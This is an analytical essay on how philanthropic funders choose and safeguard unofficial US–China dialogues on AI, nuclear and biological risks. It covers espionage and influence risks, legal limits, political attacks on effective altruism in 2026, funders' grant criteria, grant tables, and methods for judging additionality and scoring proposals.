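Intelligence officers may attend a dialogue to collect information or to introduce ideas. Collection is routine. A former official who took part in Founders Pledge-funded talks on AI and biological risks assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was "to collect information on us, as well". The words "as well" reflect the fact that American participants also brief their own government.

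The risk is probably greatest in the informal parts of a meeting. Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the official sessions and speak more frankly afterwards. Organisers told Ruhl that the real progress happens "at the bar", and several recommended evening drinks. But an engineer relaxed enough to be frank may also mention something about an unreleased model. Observers can also learn from behaviour, for instance by noticing which American experts would settle for less in a negotiation.

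An influence operation tries to change what foreign experts and activists argue for at home. The Soviet KGB did this through an operation called MARS, and the East German Stasi through one called Friedenskampf, or "peace struggle". Both targeted Western peace movements, partly through unofficial diplomacy between citizens.

The record of Pugwash, the Cold War scientists' conferences, is more mixed. One Reagan administration official described its leaders as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". A literature review by Paul Rubinson, which Founders Pledge cites, found that critics often relied on Red Scare rhetoric. It also found that around 1960 the Soviet government cynically used peace initiatives to justify its weapons development and return to nuclear testing.

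However, Western scientists at Pugwash also influenced the Soviet side, helping to turn Soviet leaders against missile defences. A link to a Communist intelligence service did not guarantee that a participant would help Moscow. Antonín Šnejdárek, the Pugwash contact who told Kissinger about Moscow's fears, was also involved in Czech intelligence. The evidence shows that Soviet-bloc services tried to steer Western peace groups, but not that they controlled Pugwash. The Reagan official's remark was an opinion, but such opinions can stop governments from considering a dialogue's ideas.

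### Which safeguards address which risks

Ruhl recommends several precautions, and most of them work against one risk and do little about the others.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces most | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing participants beforehand | Careless disclosure | Deliberate leaks, and whatever observers infer from behaviour |
| Debriefing participants afterwards | False claims that participants might pass on to officials | Information that participants have already given away |
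| Keeping governments informed | Interference with official diplomacy | Intelligence collection and disinformation |
| Excluding sensitive topics | Loss of dangerous or valuable technical knowledge | Attempts to change participants' political views |
| Checking where the money comes from | Secret sponsorship by a government | Open persuasion by delegates |

Excluding sensitive topics is the best protection against leaks because participants don't have to decide mid-conversation what is safe to say. An organiser could go further and invite nobody who knows valuable secrets, but that would exclude the scientists whose assessment would be most valuable in a crisis, because they are likely to know whether a suspicious training run is real.

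Debriefing is more useful against disinformation, if it happens before participants report to officials, but it is weak against a patient influence operation. A participant who has come to believe a misleading argument will repeat it sincerely, and colleagues who attended the same meetings may believe it too. An organiser could ask a sceptical expert who did not attend to read the conclusions before anyone sends them to a government.

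Keeping governments informed makes an unofficial meeting look more official. This is probably a small drawback for US–China talks, where each side already expects the other to report home.

Organisers have to carry out most of these precautions, so a funder's main safeguard is choosing a careful organiser. Before paying, the funder can ask for the list of excluded topics, the debriefing plan and the names of the other donors.

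### The law on unofficial talks

In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 makes certain unauthorised diplomatic negotiations a crime. Ruhl advises organisers to be very clear that they are unofficial, and notes that similar laws may exist elsewhere. Experts are probably a long way from breaking the Act when they compare their views on AI accidents, but they may be closer when they draft an agreement and bargain over its terms. Drafting is also one of the most useful parts of unofficial talks. An organiser who plans to include it should consult a lawyer and tell the government in advance.

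In China, legal restrictions on philanthropic money can prevent a foreign funder from supporting a policy institute directly. Even where a grant is legal, the funder may not understand the policymaking process well enough to choose a recipient, or may subsidise a sensitive technology by mistake. Joint meetings appeal to donors partly because paying for them avoids some of these problems, but a funder still has to check the rules before covering a Chinese delegate's costs.

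### Trust in Beijing and Washington

The same grant can reassure officials in one country and alarm those in another. Coefficient Giving's support for better enforcement of chip controls gives officials in Washington evidence that the funder is not helping China, but it also gives officials in Beijing a reason to be wary of any dialogue the funder pays for.

A funder's nationality creates a similar problem. Sponsors from neutral countries, whom Ruhl prefers, may seem less suspicious in Beijing, but Americans may regard their money as foreign. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026), an American policy group, accused the charities of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker of putting "dark money" into American advocacy, including groups that wanted a moratorium on data centres. Although that accusation was about data centres, a Swiss sponsor of US–China talks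 could expect similar treatment.

Financial ties can also make a funder look partial. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of safety funding to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether donors who profit when American AI companies succeed want those companies to win. Critics in Washington suspect that safety warnings serve one company. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, claims that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. A donor's shares do not reveal the purpose of a grant, but a funder is better off disclosing them than letting critics find them first.

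Some funders already support both great power competition and dialogue. The Carnegie Corporation did so in a single grant to CNAS. Founders Pledge has supported talks among Americans, Chinese and Russians through a RAND project on risks in space, as part of a grant of about $3 million. RAND is a capable organiser with good access to American officials, but its long relationship with the US military is obvious to Chinese participants.

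A funder can consistently want China to have fewer advanced chips and the US and Chinese navies to call each other when a drone malfunctions. Problems arise when it sponsors a dialogue on the same subject as its advocacy. Suppose a Chinese engineer explains at a private meeting how her company copes with a chip shortage, and the meeting's sponsor also pays analysts in Washington to find gaps in the export controls. Even if nobody passes on her remarks, she has good reason to think somebody might.

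One funder can therefore pay for both export-control advocacy and a dialogue on crisis communication, if it tells the participants about both. It should leave talks on chip supplies or on verifying computing power to another funder, unless it can convincingly separate the two programmes. At a minimum, the dialogue's organisers should control its notes, and grantees who work on export controls should not see them. Concealing the advocacy grants would be worse than either choice, because discovery would discredit the organiser as well as the funder.

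### The attacks on effective altruism in 2026

Many AI safety donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find how money and time can do the most good. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, lists Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn among the movement's patrons. The Trump administration began attacking the movement by name in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives had called for slower AI development.

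The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". President Trump's adviser David Sacks placed groups linked to effective altruism in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could handicap the United States, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous", Forlini reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). In a post quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump predicted that people who warn about AI would turn out to be working for others who did not have American interests at heart.

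A memo that circulated in the White House accused the movement of valuing "foreigners over citizens" and "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, say in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it, though some news reports called it a White House memo.

Parts of this account are true. Groups with links to effective altruism have funded AI safety work for years, and Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, once shared a home with Amodei and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic. These facts show that a small, well-connected network has had a large influence on AI safety, but neither they nor Trump's post,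 as quoted, gives any evidence that anyone in it works for a foreign government. Coefficient Giving's support for groups that want tighter chip controls is also evidence against the claim that such funders strengthen China.

Congressional Republicans made a separate accusation in the same month that is easy to confuse with the attacks on effective altruism. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) describes a letter in which two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate charities that oppose data centres. They said a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai, had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups. They also asked whether donor-advised funds, which can keep a donor's name private, had concealed foreign money.

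OpenAI gave some evidence of Chinese activity on this issue in June, when it said it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users posed as Americans and produced posts against American data centres. But OpenAI did not say that foreigners were directing ordinary opposition to data centres, and the letter targeted Singham's network, not the donors who pay for AI safety.

The attacks that Scribner describes concerned regulation, the pace of AI development and the movement's beliefs, not funding for US–China dialogue. The administration was arranging an AI dialogue with Beijing that month, so it evidently did not object to all such talks. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation did accuse effective altruists of seeking "globalist governance agreements" that would help China. That charge threatens funders of binding limits more than funders of crisis channels.

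A dispute over an April panel bore more directly on dialogue. Senator Bernie Sanders held the panel on Capitol Hill about the existential threat of AI, and two of the four speakers were Chinese. Zeng Yi leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan advises China's State Council. Fox News' *Chinese propaganda, Singham network, foreign dark money linked to campaigns* reports that Xue called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation. The Bitcoin Policy Institute included the panel in its report on foreign influence.

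Xue holds an official position, and an audience should know about it. The similarity between his message and that of Chinese state media is much weaker evidence, because people with no connection to Beijing also doubt that China is racing. Sam Lyman, who spoke for the institute, conceded that the two countries might one day have to negotiate on AI safety. But if a public panel with two Chinese experts can attract this accusation, a private meeting with 20 of them certainly could.

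The movement's defenders have mostly responded to the criticism of its values. The philosopher Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, wrote that he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire, and pointed to the lives that donors have saved through recommended charities. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health still receives much more of the movement's money than AI. Dario and Daniela Amodei say they are not effective altruists. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, called the attacks too crude but agreed that the movement can reach odd conclusions.

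These replies rebut the caricature, but an official in Washington cannot learn from them how a particular grant affects the balance of power with China. A funder of dialogue could answer that question by publishing the grant's purpose, its organisers and the rules on what participants may discuss.

### Neutral enough

Almost nothing that affects two rivals will affect them equally, so a funder who insisted on perfect neutrality would make almost no grants. A more practical test compares the benefit both sides share with the advantage one side gains. Suppose a project on testing AI models produces 20 units of shared safety but also shifts the balance towards China. The funder does not know whether the shift would add 30 units of benefit or do 30 units of harm. If *p* is the chance that the shift would be beneficial, the project's expected value is 20 + 30*p* − 30(1 − *p*), or 60*p* − 10. The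 project is worthwhile if *p* is above one-sixth.

If the shared benefit were only 5 units, *p* would have to be above about 42%, and the funder would need an opinion on whether China should gain. If the shift were smaller than the shared benefit, the funder would need no such opinion, and the measure could reasonably be called neutral in effect. The measure might still not go ahead, because a government that expects the shift to go against it may refuse to take part, however large the shared benefit.

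Funders can do more about how neutral they appear. Ruhl suggests that coalitions of funders may reduce fears of undue influence, since no single donor can set the agenda. This works only if the members are different from one another. Three foundations whose money comes from the same circle of technology investors will look like one foundation. A Chinese co-funder might reassure Beijing, but after the letter from Smith and Moolenaar it could be a serious liability in Washington. It may be simpler for each side to pay its own delegates' costs and for a mixed group of donors to pay for the venue.

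When delegations meet in a third country, neither has to be the other's guest. This can make attendance easier to defend at home, but it cannot give them a shared agenda. When the two official delegations met in Geneva in 2024, they still wanted to discuss different things.

Bipartisan delegations mainly address distrust in Washington. Ruhl thinks advocates in both parties would make a new administration less likely to restrict the talks. He also notes that Republican presidents have found it easier to get treaties through the Senate, allegedly because Republican senators vote on party lines while Democrats tend to support arms control anyway. A dialogue whose ideas might end up in a treaty therefore needs Republicans who understand and believe in them.

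Adding a few Republicans to a delegation is not enough. *From effective altruists to MAGA*, in the Washington Examiner, quotes a document that accuses the movement of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover" while its staff, donors and policies remain overwhelmingly Democratic. Whether or not that is fair, critics would describe a delegation the same way if its organisers recruited one retired Republican official after settling everything else. They would find it much harder to dismiss conservatives who had helped choose the topics, the organiser and the other guests.

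## How the criteria decide which grants are made

Founders Pledge, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy all publish criteria for choosing grants, but only Founders Pledge organises its programme around relations between great powers. The other two allow such work but don't say whether it should favour one side, both or neither. The same criteria could therefore encourage both an applicant planning US–China talks and one planning research on tighter chip controls.

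### What funders say they will pay for

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists six considerations for a grant:

- what would happen without it
- whether the fund trusts the partners
- whether the work could cause harm or spread dangerous information
- whether it fills a funding gap
- how strong the organisation is
- whether there is an opportunity that will soon pass

None of these criteria directly concerns which country would gain from a grant. Founders Pledge's belief in great power cooperation partly makes up for this, because it gives the fund's managers a reason to prefer a dialogue to a campaign for an American lead. Founders Pledge also says it fills gaps where the largest funders' money is too slow, "too politically constrained, or too closely associated with specific actors". That could matter to Chinese participants who distrust a sponsor that has funded work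 on chip controls.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* called for work on AI governance and closed on 25 January 2026. It covered six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, AI companies' own policies, international governance, law, and research on strategy and threats. International governance included improving "coordination and cooperation among key state actors", but the call did not name the states. Coefficient Giving ruled out only work with little relevance to catastrophic risks from AI and work that fitted better under another of its AI calls.

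Neither exclusion ruled out work on great power relations or work that would help one side. In an earlier version of the call, *Request for proposals*, Open Philanthropy's examples of research it might support included a report on secure and governable chips and another on national competitiveness in the semiconductor supply chain.

For a dialogue, the usual minimum grant size could matter more than the list of subjects. Coefficient Giving typically starts with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and prefers that other funders pay for smaller projects. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a single dialogue session at $100,000 to $300,000. An organiser would have needed to plan two $150,000 meetings a year, rather than one, to reach the usual minimum. There was an exception for small projects that other funders had rejected, but organisers of single meetings still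 had a reason to try elsewhere first. The earlier version of the call suggested Founders Pledge, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others.

Coefficient Giving has since moved staff time from this call to finding gaps itself. It expects to open more calls on AI governance but has not said when.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes nuclear work focused on wars that would involve the United States, Russia and China. Its description of AI grants does not mention great powers, and neither does the short account of Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, which pays for research, engineering, communications and advocacy. These omissions do not mean that Longview refuses to fund work on great power relations, since it reported in 2025 that another of its funds had supported discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control.

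Two of Longview's general principles also affect the choice. Longview says it counts everyone equally, so it could fund work to strengthen America only if an American lead made people everywhere safer. It also describes itself as risk-neutral, which means accepting a substantial chance of failure when the average result is good enough. Stephen Clare's preference for grants with the least potential for harm would lead to more cautious choices.

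The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised about $152 million in gifts and grants, according to Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities. Its procedure, the S-Process, combines an algorithm with a series of meetings to produce recommendations for several donors once or twice a year. The recommendation for a dialogue or a treaty campaign will depend on the views of that round's participants.

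The Future of Life Institute gave general support to Encode, which later helped organise the 2026 open letter on pacing AI. The institute is therefore willing to fund a group that favours preparing for limits, but one grant is not enough to tell how the institute would judge a dialogue or a project on chip controls.

### Three tests for a dialogue

Founders Pledge has more specific tests for unofficial diplomacy. It considers whether the topic is important, whether the organiser can bring the right people together, and whether the results will reach policymakers.

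Some people in the field told Christian Ruhl that meeting matters more than what the participants discuss. He thinks this may be partly true for building trust, but not for the other ways a dialogue could reduce risk. The first test therefore excludes meetings held mainly so that participants can meet. Ford Foundation's *For the policy institute to conduct trilateral dialogues on development cooperation* records an $850,000 grant in 2023 for talks among China, the United States and countries in the Global South. Those talks may be good for development, but a funder concerned with extreme risks would have little reason to pay for them.

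The second test excludes organisers who cannot attract influential people. Ruhl advises funders to check an organiser's claims with experts who know the relevant officials and institutions, and cites RAND's advice to invite people of equal rank from each side. A record of high-level meetings is good evidence that an organiser can arrange more, but a funder who relied only on that record would keep paying the same institutions, even if a newcomer had better contacts in Beijing.

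The test also changes what counts as good value. Ruhl defends spending on comfortable hotels and business-class flights if they attract senior people and encourage frank talk outside the formal sessions. A $300,000 meeting with two advisers whom leaders trust could be a better use of money than a $100,000 meeting with none, but a funder used to comparing charities by their overheads might reject the more expensive one.

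The third test excludes a meeting that produces good ideas but has no plan for delivering them. Ruhl suggests trips to Washington, roundtables and private briefings, and says the ideas should reach the relevant people on both sides. Scientists who only want to solve a technical problem together may do better at an ordinary international conference. Founders Pledge made one grant, of $50,000, mainly to improve the delivery of ideas. It helped the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, work with Brookings to brief American officials on an existing US–China dialogue. The briefings don't inform officials in Beijing, whom Brookings has to reach mainly through its Chinese partners.

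A dialogue could pass all three tests and still favour one side. For example, a private meeting of American and allied experts on how to close gaps in chip controls would have an important topic, influential guests and a clear route to officials.

### Where the dialogue money has gone

Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. By its own estimate of what a session costs, that would pay for three to 40 sessions a year across AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The total is far less than AI safety donors have given to American security think tanks.

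Founders Pledge is one of the largest funders in this small field. Its earlier grants, including some it arranged for other donors, mostly went to one organiser each. It lists $100,000 for a US–China dialogue run by Carnegie China, $100,000 for the Brookings talks on AI, €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks, and $200,000 for nuclear talks run by Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii.

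Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants that year worth about $1.68 million. Six were for dialogues. The table shows those six and two more from October 2026.

| Date | Organiser or partner | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | INHR | US–China talks on advanced AI and biosecurity | $200,000 |
| 2025 | Pacific Forum | US–China–Russia talks on nuclear weapons and strategy | $250,000 |
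| 2025 | CNAS | AI talks among the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $250,000 |
| 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Planning for US–China talks on highly advanced AI | $140,000 |
| 2025 | Inter Mediate | Talks among nuclear experts from linked pairs of countries | $40,000 |
| 2025 | Brookings and Hoover | Briefings for US officials on an existing US–China dialogue | $50,000 |
| October 2026 | Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN's disarmament research institute | Annual talks and exercises on AI and nuclear weapons | $100,000 |
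| October 2026 | Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, among others | US–China discussions and a US–Russia exercise on conflict in space | $80,000 |

The 2025 dialogue grants come to $930,000, about 55% of the year's total. The largest grant, $400,000, was for research on how to end a nuclear war. The other three grants paid for AI journalism, expertise on AI and biology for the US government, and teaching arms control negotiators about AI.

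The CNAS grant differs from the others because it funds talks in which no rival of the United States takes part. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make many of the chips and machines that advanced AI needs, and export controls are on the agenda. The talks could help these countries agree on safety standards, but they could also help them act together against China. A funder who supported only neutral measures would need to know which of these the organisers intended. Even Founders Pledge, the funder most committed to cooperation between great powers, does not fund only neutral work. Its *Reducing global risks* lists among its donors' achievements research that presented the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI labs evade chip controls.

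A funder's priorities can also shift while its principles stay the same. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, none of them for a dialogue between states. The nonprofit FAR.AI received $500,000 and the nonprofit Apart Research $200,000 to test whether AI models manipulate people. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 to make test results easier to compare. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, and Future Matters $301,600 to help about 130 organisations coordinate their work.

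A deadline prompted the testing grants. The European Union's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August, and Founders Pledge thought the office lacked the means to test for manipulation. Even FAR.AI, which also acts as an umbrella organisation for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, received its grant for tests. The fund apparently gave more weight in those months to a short-lived opportunity, one of its six considerations, than to the general case for diplomacy.

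Other foundations have supported the scientists' dialogues directly. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the AI policy work of the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Ford Foundation's *For a series of Track II dialogues and research projects* lists a $209,000 grant for US–China dialogues in 2021, before the recent interest in AI.

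### Five proposals under four positions

Suppose a funder receives five applications:

- American and Chinese experts want to draft a protocol that sets out which AI incidents the two governments should report to each other.
- Leading scientists from both countries want to meet to discuss how developers could lose control of AI.
- Engineers want to build a reliable way to check where an AI chip is.
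- A think tank wants to campaign for tighter American export controls.
- A campaign group wants to build public support for a treaty that limits AI development.

The table shows how a funder would probably judge them under each of the four positions.

| Proposal | Stay out | Neutral measures only | Strengthen one side | Limits on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident protocol | No | Yes | Perhaps, if it leaves the leader free to move ahead | Yes, as a first step |
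| Scientists' dialogue | No | Yes, if it avoids sensitive topics | No, unless the leader learns more than it reveals | Yes, if limits are on the agenda |
| Chip-location checks | Only for uses at home, such as finding stolen chips | Only if both sides can use them | Yes, to catch smugglers | Yes, to help check an agreement |
| Export-control campaign | No | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Treaty campaign | No | Usually no | No | Yes |

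The incident protocol has the broadest support. When Founders Pledge launched its fund, it said it might support a similar idea, an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Even a funder who wants the United States to win has reason to prevent an accidental war, though that funder might think the money would do more good if spent on chip enforcement.

The case for the scientists' dialogue depends more on who attends and what they discuss. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao have attended the existing dialogues, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A warning from such scientists can carry authority in both countries. A funder who wants binding limits would want them to discuss what an agreement should prohibit, while one who supports an American lead would worry that they might give away useful research.

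The treaty campaign fails the neutral test even though the treaty would bind both countries. A halt would end the American lead, so the two countries would give up different things. A funder with a looser test might still support the campaign if the shared benefit seemed much larger than the effect on the balance of power. A supporter of binding limits could also back some export controls, because a treaty might need them to keep chips away from countries that refused to join.

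Chip-location checks are the hardest to classify because the same device can serve several purposes. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The code is meant to stop another machine from answering in the chip's place.

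The device is a tool for enforcing export controls if only American officials receive the results, and only for chips sold abroad. It could help to verify an agreement if both governments can check chips in each other's declared data centres, although inspectors would learn where a chip was but not what it was doing. A company that used the device only to find chips stolen from its own warehouse would hardly affect the balance between the powers.

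A funder cannot predict how the device will be used from the applicants' intentions alone. Engineers might design it for a treaty, but the US government could adopt it for export enforcement long before any treaty existed. A funder who accepts only neutral measures could reduce this problem by paying for a design that lets both sides test the device and check the results. But publishing the design would not prevent American officials from using the device alone. If that use seemed likely to come first, a consistent funder would reject the project or admit to making an exception.

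Coefficient Giving's call for proposals was mainly for work that developed and tested ideas, so the protocol and the location device would have fitted more easily than the two campaigns. But its published criteria would not have favored one position over another, so a research project on tightening export controls would have been as eligible as one on designing a treaty. Staff would have had to choose between them based on their own views about China, the value of a lead and the chance of an agreement.

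### What private money adds once governments are talking

Founders Pledge's claim that a grant reduces risk depends on the grant's additionality, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. *Reducing global catastrophic risks* says that the relationships Founders Pledge supports create routes to cooperation that governments "won't build alone". The US and China have since agreed to hold official talks on AI and set up an incident channel. A grant made mainly to prove that such talks were possible would now achieve little.

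Private money can become more useful and easier to replace at the same time. Suppose a $200,000 grant pays for one session, and there is a 30% chance that someone else would have paid for it. On average the grant adds 0.7 sessions, at a cost of about $286,000 per extra session. If official talks make the subject fashionable and that chance rises to 80%, the grant adds only 0.2 sessions, at a cost of $1 million per extra session.

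But officials who have started negotiating may have more use for outside ideas. Suppose they adopt something from 5% of sessions when there are no official talks, and from 20% once talks are under way. The grant then adds a 3.5% chance of a useful result in the first case (0.7 × 5%) and a 4% chance in the second (0.2 × 20%). These figures are invented, but they show why a funder should not stop paying for dialogues just because official talks have begun.

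The effect will differ between projects. Meetings that introduce experts to each other have lost some value if the same experts now advise the official delegations. Work on questions that negotiators have not had time to answer, such as what should trigger an alert, has probably gained value. Brookings took a similar view when the two governments were preparing their first AI talks, saying its dialogue with Tsinghua would continue alongside them and identify areas for cooperation. Unofficial contacts would also remain if the official talks broke down.

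A government might also be willing to pay for the work. If the State Department already planned to hire experts to draft alert thresholds, a grant for the same drafting would mostly save the department money. The grant might still be worthwhile if the department needed a year to approve a contract and the next round of talks was two months away. It would then prevent ten months of delay, though the project would have happened without it.

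The grant to Pacific Forum is the best evidence that funding a dialogue made a difference. According to Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, the only dialogue between the United States and China on strategic nuclear issues was close to collapse for lack of money when it received $200,000. The participants then met in person for the first time in five years. This is the funder's own account, and another donor might have stepped in later, but a restart after a funding gap is much stronger evidence than a grant to a programme that already had several sponsors.

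Other areas have too many similar meetings. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* says that leading Chinese AI experts have been invited to several dialogues on similar topics, while other important subjects get no attention. To reduce the overlap, Founders Pledge helped create a forum that brings together organisers, funders and American officials twice a year. The initial grant was $429,000, roughly the cost of one to four dialogue sessions. The forum would justify that cost if it made a few repetitive meetings useful, but people outside the field can't easily tell whether it has.

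To judge additionality, a donor to a fund has to consider both whether the fund's next grant depends on the donation and whether the grantee's work depends on that grant. On 3 December 2025, the Founders Pledge fund held about $7.5 million, more than four times what it had granted that year. It had received much of its money late in the year and planned to spend most of it over the following quarters. An extra donation that month would probably not have produced another dialogue straight away, because the fund's immediate limit was finding and approving projects. A donor who cared only about dialogues might have done more by giving directly to an organiser with a specific funding gap.

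Competition for grants can also show where money is short. Founders Pledge, Longview and two other funders received nearly 500 applications for the first round of their joint fund for reducing nuclear dangers, and they chose 12 projects (about 2.4%) worth $5.44 million in total. Many of the rejected projects may have been weak, but the best of them probably had some value. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) requires applicants to show "a clear, plausible link" between their work and lower nuclear risk. Demand for grants is less visible for AI dialogues, so a funder has to ask organisers and other donors what is going unfunded.

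### Formal scoring and discretion

Critics within the AI safety movement complain that its funders rarely judge governance grants by formal criteria. They propose that funders publish a scoring sheet that assigns points to each desirable quality and explains what an applicant must do to earn them. Staff could overrule the scores but would have to write down why.

Coefficient Giving's call listed six criteria: a plausible plan for reducing catastrophic risk, the applicant's record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Coefficient Giving evaluated applications "holistically" and did not publish how much weight each criterion carried, so applicants could not tell whether an excellent record would make up for a doubtful plan.

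Scoring would be especially useful for work on great power relations because staff can mistake their disagreement with a proposal for a flaw in its quality. A grantmaker who thinks that talking to Beijing is naive might give a dialogue's organisers low marks for strategic judgement without noticing that the objection is to dialogue itself. Another who opposes export controls might be just as hard on a proposal for them. A form with separate questions about the applicant's competence and the expected effect on each country would make this mistake easier to notice. It would also help applicants decide whether to apply and let outsiders challenge the funder's priorities.

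Defenders of discretion worry that applicants will work for points instead of results. If a funder awarded points for every former official at a meeting, organisers could invite retired ambassadors who no longer know anyone in government. Requiring recent contact with officials would help, but a funder would then have to verify contacts that participants may want to keep private. Ruhl calls evaluating policy advocacy an "elusive craft", and thinks judging an organiser's ability to attract the right people is similar.

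A badly designed scoring sheet can also contradict the funder's own reasoning. Suppose Founders Pledge gave a dialogue up to 10 points on each of its three tests. One dialogue might score 10 for its topic, 10 for its guests and 0 for its route to policymakers, while another might score 6 on each. Adding the scores would put the first dialogue ahead, by 20 points to 18, even though its ideas would not reach policymakers. Multiplying them would give 0 and 216. Multiplication fits the funder's reasoning better, because a dialogue needs all three qualities to affect policy, but a minimum score on each test would be simpler.

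Funders of AI governance also get little feedback that could help them improve their scoring. A foundation that pays for crisis talks can't count the wars it prevented the way a foundation that pays for malaria nets can count malaria cases. Critics reply that this makes written criteria more important, since staff who rarely discover their mistakes have more reason to check their reasoning in advance. Defenders can reply that precise scores would create false confidence. Both points are reasonable, but funders can avoid trusting the scores too much and still write down the reasons for their decisions.

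Longview's staff work through a fixed set of questions, including what would happen without the grant and why it might fail. At least two of them must consider the opportunity exceptional before Longview recommends it. Donors then receive the case for the grant, the best case against it, and numerical predictions about its results. This process leaves the decision to human judgement but creates a record that others can check.

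Predictions work best when they concern observable steps. A funder could estimate a 70% chance that officials from both countries will receive a briefing within six months of a dialogue. If it made 20 such predictions, it should expect about 14 to come true. If only eight did, it would have good reason to trust its staff's optimism less. Even accurate predictions would not prove that the briefings made anyone safer.

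Ruhl favours funding over several years because he thinks repeated meetings among the same people build more trust than single events. But long grants make it harder to hold an organiser to account, and he leaves open how a funder should deal with this. A funder could make later payments depend on who attended and whether they briefed their governments. Making payments depend on a joint statement would be riskier, because organisers might press participants to publish something before they had agreed on anything important.
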